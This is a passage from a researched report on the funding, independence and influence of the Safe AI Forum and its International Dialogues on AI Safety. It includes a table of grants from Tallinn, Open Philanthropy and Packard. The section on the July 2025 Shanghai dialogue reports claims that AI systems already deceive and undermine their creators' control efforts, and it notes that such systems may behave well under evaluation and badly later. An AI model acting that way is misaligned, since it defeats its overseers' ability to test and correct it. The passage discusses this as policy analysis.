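The round took place in the second half of 2024, so most of SAIF's $580,000 probably came too late for the Venice meeting. The SFF also repeated its warning that some grants might never happen. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn (2025) put his 2024 grants at $51 million and said some had been slow to pay out, but he didn't say whether SAIF's was one of them.

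### A second grant, paid to SAIF itself

Tallinn's other grant came through the SFF's Initiative Committee, which has a much simpler procedure. The committee consists of Tallinn, the SFF advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time, who approve or reject each proposal. It doesn't take applications but looks for groups that might serve its priorities and approaches them, so the idea of funding the dialogues this way very likely came from the donor's side.

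The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for "General support of International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS)". The recipient is the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, SAIF's legal name. The SFF's cumulative list includes both this grant and the $580,000 one, with different rounds, purposes and payees, so they are almost certainly separate.

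Tallinn's $500,000 grant is the clearest link so far between a donor and the meetings, because he gave it specifically for the dialogues. Open Philanthropy's grants were for SAIF's "work on AI policy", and the $580,000 was for SAIF in general, which also does research and advises other non-profits. The entry for Tallinn's grant gives a year but no month, so some of the money may have paid for the Venice meeting, but it could equally have gone towards preparing the next one.

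The change of payee shows that SAIF had its own legal entity, which could take a large grant directly. It doesn't show exactly when, because a grant listed under 2024 might have been paid in 2025. It also doesn't prove that the $500,000 came after the $580,000. SAIF may have applied to the S-Process while it still needed FAR AI to receive its money, and the SFF may never have updated the entry. If the $580,000 was one of the slow grants, it could even have gone directly to SAIF.

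### Leaving FAR AI

FAR AI announced on 1 May 2025 that SAIF had become an independent non-profit. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, both organisations had always meant the sponsorship to be temporary. They had to wait until SAIF obtained 501(c)(3) status to start moving its activities to the new organisation. This US tax category for charities lets American donors deduct their gifts and makes it far easier for foundations to give.

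FAR AI's own pages disagree on when SAIF separated from it. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the spin-out to the latter half of 2024, while FAR AI's profile of SAIF's director, *Fynn Heide*, dates SAIF's launch as an independent non-profit to 2025. The *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review*, from the end of 2024, still describes the SAIF team as fiscally sponsored. So does SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI, dated five days before the announcement. That page may have reused an old biography.

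Most of this makes sense if the separation took several months. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, an undated page on FAR AI's site, calls SAIF a 501(c)(3) non-profit but lists only three dialogues, so it dates from after Venice and probably from before the Shanghai meeting of July 2025. SAIF most likely had its own charity by late 2024, while FAR AI was still running some of its affairs, and completed the separation in spring 2025. The payee on Tallinn's $500,000 grant fits that timeline.

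During those months SAIF could have had money both in its own account and in funds that FAR AI held for it. A sponsor normally hands over whatever is left when a project leaves. If FAR AI did so, the transfer could appear in a tax filing as a grant from FAR AI to SAIF, but it should not be counted as new funding because Open Philanthropy or Tallinn had already given the money.

Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, joined SAIF's board to provide continuity and strategic guidance. Although he serves in a personal capacity, this gives the head of SAIF's former sponsor a say in how it is run. SAIF became legally independent of FAR AI but still relied on much the same donors. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had each backed both organisations in 2024 or shortly before.

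## Packard's grants, the Shanghai meeting and the record to date, 2025 to 2026

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the third donor with published grants for the dialogues, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Published grants for SAIF's work now total about $2.7 million. SAIF held its fourth dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025 and planned a fifth for early 2026, but no statement from a fifth meeting seems to be public. One of the conveners says governments have used the results of the dialogues, but there is little independent evidence of this.

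### Packard's two grants

Packard is a large general foundation set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife. The Packard Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2025), its tax return for 2024, reports assets of $8.55 billion and about $350 million in grants paid that year. Many of the foundation's grants are for the environment and science. In July 2024 it granted $1.42 million to Seafood Legacy, a company in Tokyo, nearly five times what the dialogues got in 2025.

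The Packard Foundation's grants database entry, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists both grants under SAIF's legal name, each for 12 months. The 2025 grant is for the dialogues, and the 2026 grant is "core support" for them, which normally means the recipient can spend the money on running costs as it sees fit. Packard has given much less than Open Philanthropy or Tallinn, but it earmarked all of its money specifically for the dialogues.

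Packard also filed the first grant under Special Initiatives, a mixed category, and the second under Just Societies, in a branch called Democracy, Rights, and Governance. The move to a regular programme might mean longer-term support for the dialogues, but the amount halved at the same time, so the 2026 grant could equally be a step towards ending support. Packard gives no reason for either change.

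Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had both funded work on AI risk for years. Packard is not known for funding such work, so its support suggests that the dialogues can appeal to donors outside the field. That partly answers the worry that everyone paying for the meetings already agreed about extreme risk. But the new funding area, a programme for democracy and rights, is a bit awkward because it may not look neutral to a Chinese official, and Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to find donors whom all sides would see as neutral.

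Packard may have started funding the dialogues earlier. Grantable's compilation of tax filings includes $300,000 from Packard to FAR AI in 2024, under Special Initiatives. FAR AI was still SAIF's fiscal sponsor for most or all of that year, and the amount and funding area match the 2025 grant. It looks a lot like a first grant for the dialogues that Packard renewed once SAIF had its own charity. But the filing gives no purpose beyond Special Initiatives, and Packard could have been supporting FAR AI's own work, so the total below excludes this grant.

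### Shanghai, July 2025

SAIF held the fourth dialogue from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Andrew Yao, one of the original conveners, is the Institute's dean. The Laboratory is government-backed and develops large AI models. SAIF's promise to take no money from corporate AI labs doesn't cover the Laboratory, since it isn't a company, but any help it gave with the costs would still have come from an AI developer. IDAIS doesn't explain on its website how the three hosts split the costs.

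The website lists 32 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. At least thirteen worked for Chinese institutions or companies. Two of them were from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, so the meeting was a little more official than the label "track two" suggests. The signatories also included people from companies that build models, such as Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list, although two of the Laboratory's researchers are.

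The Shanghai meeting was about deception and loss of control. According to the signed statement, some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. It supports this claim with examples and case studies.

This goes well beyond the Beijing statement of March 2024, whose signatories wanted researchers to turn the red lines into tests before any system came close to crossing them. Sixteen months later, many of the same people reported evidence of behaviour very close to what the red line on deception was meant to rule out. The behaviour doesn't quite match that red line, which covers systems that can *consistently* mislead their designers or regulators, because a system caught deceiving its testers has failed to mislead them at least once.

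IDAIS summarises the demands under three headings. Developers should have to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red teaming, and monitoring before and after release. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Developers should also build systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safety measures to a finished system.

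The first two continue the work of Venice, but they are in some tension with the evidence of deception, because a system that tends to undermine oversight may behave well in an evaluation and badly later. Monitoring after release catches some of this. Red lines for *actions* have a similar weakness, since an inspector has to detect the action, whereas three of the five Beijing lines forbade a system to have the ability at all. Safe design would avoid the problem, but no one knows how to do it for the most advanced systems, and the Venice signatories had written that the science for that did not yet exist.

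The website also highlights different sentences in English and Chinese for Shanghai, whereas for Beijing and Venice it highlights the same sentence in both languages. The English side highlights the warning that systems already undermine control, while the Chinese side highlights the aim of keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control for the sake of human wellbeing. This may just be a layout decision, but it is the reverse of Ditchley, where the Chinese text was stronger.

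After the technical discussions, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies and presented the statement to them, as they had in Beijing. The organisers again don't name the officials, and this time they don't report a reaction.

### Since Shanghai

In March 2026, IDAIS's website still listed the fifth dialogue as an upcoming event for "early 2026", with no date or place. The organisers may have postponed it, or held it quietly without releasing a statement, though they released one for each of the first four.

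SAIF was still active in 2026. That year MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offered fellows the chance to work with Heide and two SAIF researchers, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, according to its page *Safe AI Forum*. The projects include drafting proposals for international agreements, studying how to verify such agreements, and looking for other subjects on which China and the West could coordinate.

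SAIF does not seem to have a public tax return in its own name, so its revenue, spending and reserves since independence are unknown. FAR AI has posted downloadable copies of its 2022 to 2024 returns on *We are committed to transparency*. SAIF named no donors in its description of its work from the period when FAR AI still hosted SAIF's web page.

At least one return should exist by now. US charities must file within about eleven months of the end of their financial year, even with the longest extension, and must show their returns to anyone who asks. SAIF's first returns would answer several questions that the grant databases leave open:

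- whether Tallinn's $500,000 reached SAIF in 2024 or 2025
- whether FAR AI handed over a balance when SAIF left
- how much SAIF spends in a year, and how much it has saved

The public copies would not identify the donors. But Packard's return for 2025 should list its grant to SAIF, because private foundations have to disclose who receives their grants.

The published grants for 2026 can't cover SAIF's costs on their own. Packard's $150,000 is less than the $164,567 that FAR AI paid McGurk alone in 2024, and SAIF had at least three staff in 2026. It must also be relying on earlier grants, donors who haven't disclosed their grants, or both.

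The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund covers $34.33 million in recommendations, up from $19.01 million the year before, but does not list SAIF or the dialogues. The fund says the list contains most of its recommendations and may grow. SAIF may also not have applied, especially if it had only recently received its 2024 grants. The list also excludes grants from the fund's separate Initiative Committee, which gave the $500,000.

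FAR AI does appear, with $919,000. Of this, $719,000 is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. None of it counts toward SAIF's total because FAR AI was no longer SAIF's sponsor.

The same list includes recommended grants of $311,000 for the Oxford group that Robert Trager directs and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs. Both men signed the Shanghai statement, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the people who advised Tallinn on the round's grants. Tallinn, who gave $1,080,000 for SAIF's work, therefore also supports some of the people whose agreement the dialogues announce, though none of this suggests that he influenced the statement.

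### Adding up the grants

These are the published grants for SAIF or the dialogues:

| Donor or adviser | Year | Amount | Payee | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Probably 2023 | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Probably FAR AI | Adviser's own listing; date from a secondary database |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the SFF's main round | 2024 | $580,000 | FAR AI, for SAIF | Adviser's own listing; payment not confirmed |
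| Jaan Tallinn, through the SFF's Initiative Committee | 2024 | $500,000 | SAIF | Adviser's own listing; payment not confirmed |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | SAIF | Donor's own database |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | SAIF | Donor's own database |
| **Total** | | **$2,697,513** | | |

Open Philanthropy accounts for about 43% of the total, Tallinn for 40% and Packard for 17%. If Packard's 2024 payment to FAR AI was also for the dialogues, the total rises to $2,997,513 and Packard's share to a quarter. If the two entries for Tallinn count some of the same money, which is unlikely, the total could be as low as $2,197,513.

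Only $950,000 of this was designated for the dialogues (Tallinn's $500,000 and both of Packard's grants). The rest was for SAIF's broader work, though much of it very probably went to the dialogues too.

The published grants average about $900,000 a year over 2024 to 2026. A handful of staff and one or two international meetings a year might cost roughly that much, so the grants could be most of SAIF's income. They could also be a much smaller share, because the cost of venues and travel for thirty senior people varies widely.

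The sum leaves out the Ditchley meeting, since FAR AI paid its share before anyone had published a grant to SAIF. It also leaves out any contributions from the hosts, which were the Ditchley Foundation, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Berggruen Institute and the two Shanghai institutes. This omission matters most for the two meetings in China, where the partners included a state-funded academy and a government-backed laboratory. Counting only American grants makes the dialogues look entirely American-funded, which they may not have been.

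### Evidence of influence on governments

The strongest claim comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, who said in FAR AI's announcement of the Venice statement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that governments, including China's, had used the results as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but he was a convener praising his own meetings in the organisers' press release. His claim may be true, but nobody can check it as stated because he didn't identify a policy, a regulation or another government.

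The lists of signatories are better evidence, though they show only that the dialogues had access to influential people. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the committee that drafts European standards for AI. Yi Zeng, who signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Wei Kai, one of the two signatories from the industry ministry's institute, heads its work on AI. People in such positions can put an idea directly into an official text. The lists don't show whether they did, and most of them had views on AI safety before they were invited.

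Citations in official reports would be useful evidence, but some would be weaker than they seem. Bengio, one of the dialogues' conveners, also chairs the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned after the 2023 British summit, so a citation of a dialogue in that report would not be fully independent.

The same goes for the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which asked governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026. Hinton and Bengio signed both this call and the Beijing statement, and Russell's research centre, a partner in the Ditchley meeting, helped organise the call. The people who drafted it very probably had the Beijing list in mind. That shows the scientists kept pressing the idea in public, but the governments they addressed had not yet acted on it.

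At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed on a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). AI was then a major topic during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*).

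An alert system is close to the incident reporting that the Venice signatories had proposed two years earlier, but no official on either side seems to have credited the dialogues. Diplomats could have taken the idea from the hotlines that rival nuclear powers have had since the 1960s. The former officials in Chow's report also defend the talks on different grounds, saying they give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

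There are other unofficial channels besides SAIF's meetings. Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview from the summer of 2026, features R. David Edelman, who had by then spent seven years in a separate track-two dialogue on AI and national security. That series therefore began about four years before Ditchley, and its subject is much closer than that of SAIF's meetings to an alert system for national security. If unofficial meetings did prepare the ground for the talks, it would be hard to work out how much credit each series deserved.

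There is also some evidence that governments' priorities have not moved very far. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before one of that summer's international meetings. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first. The American representative at the meeting spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.
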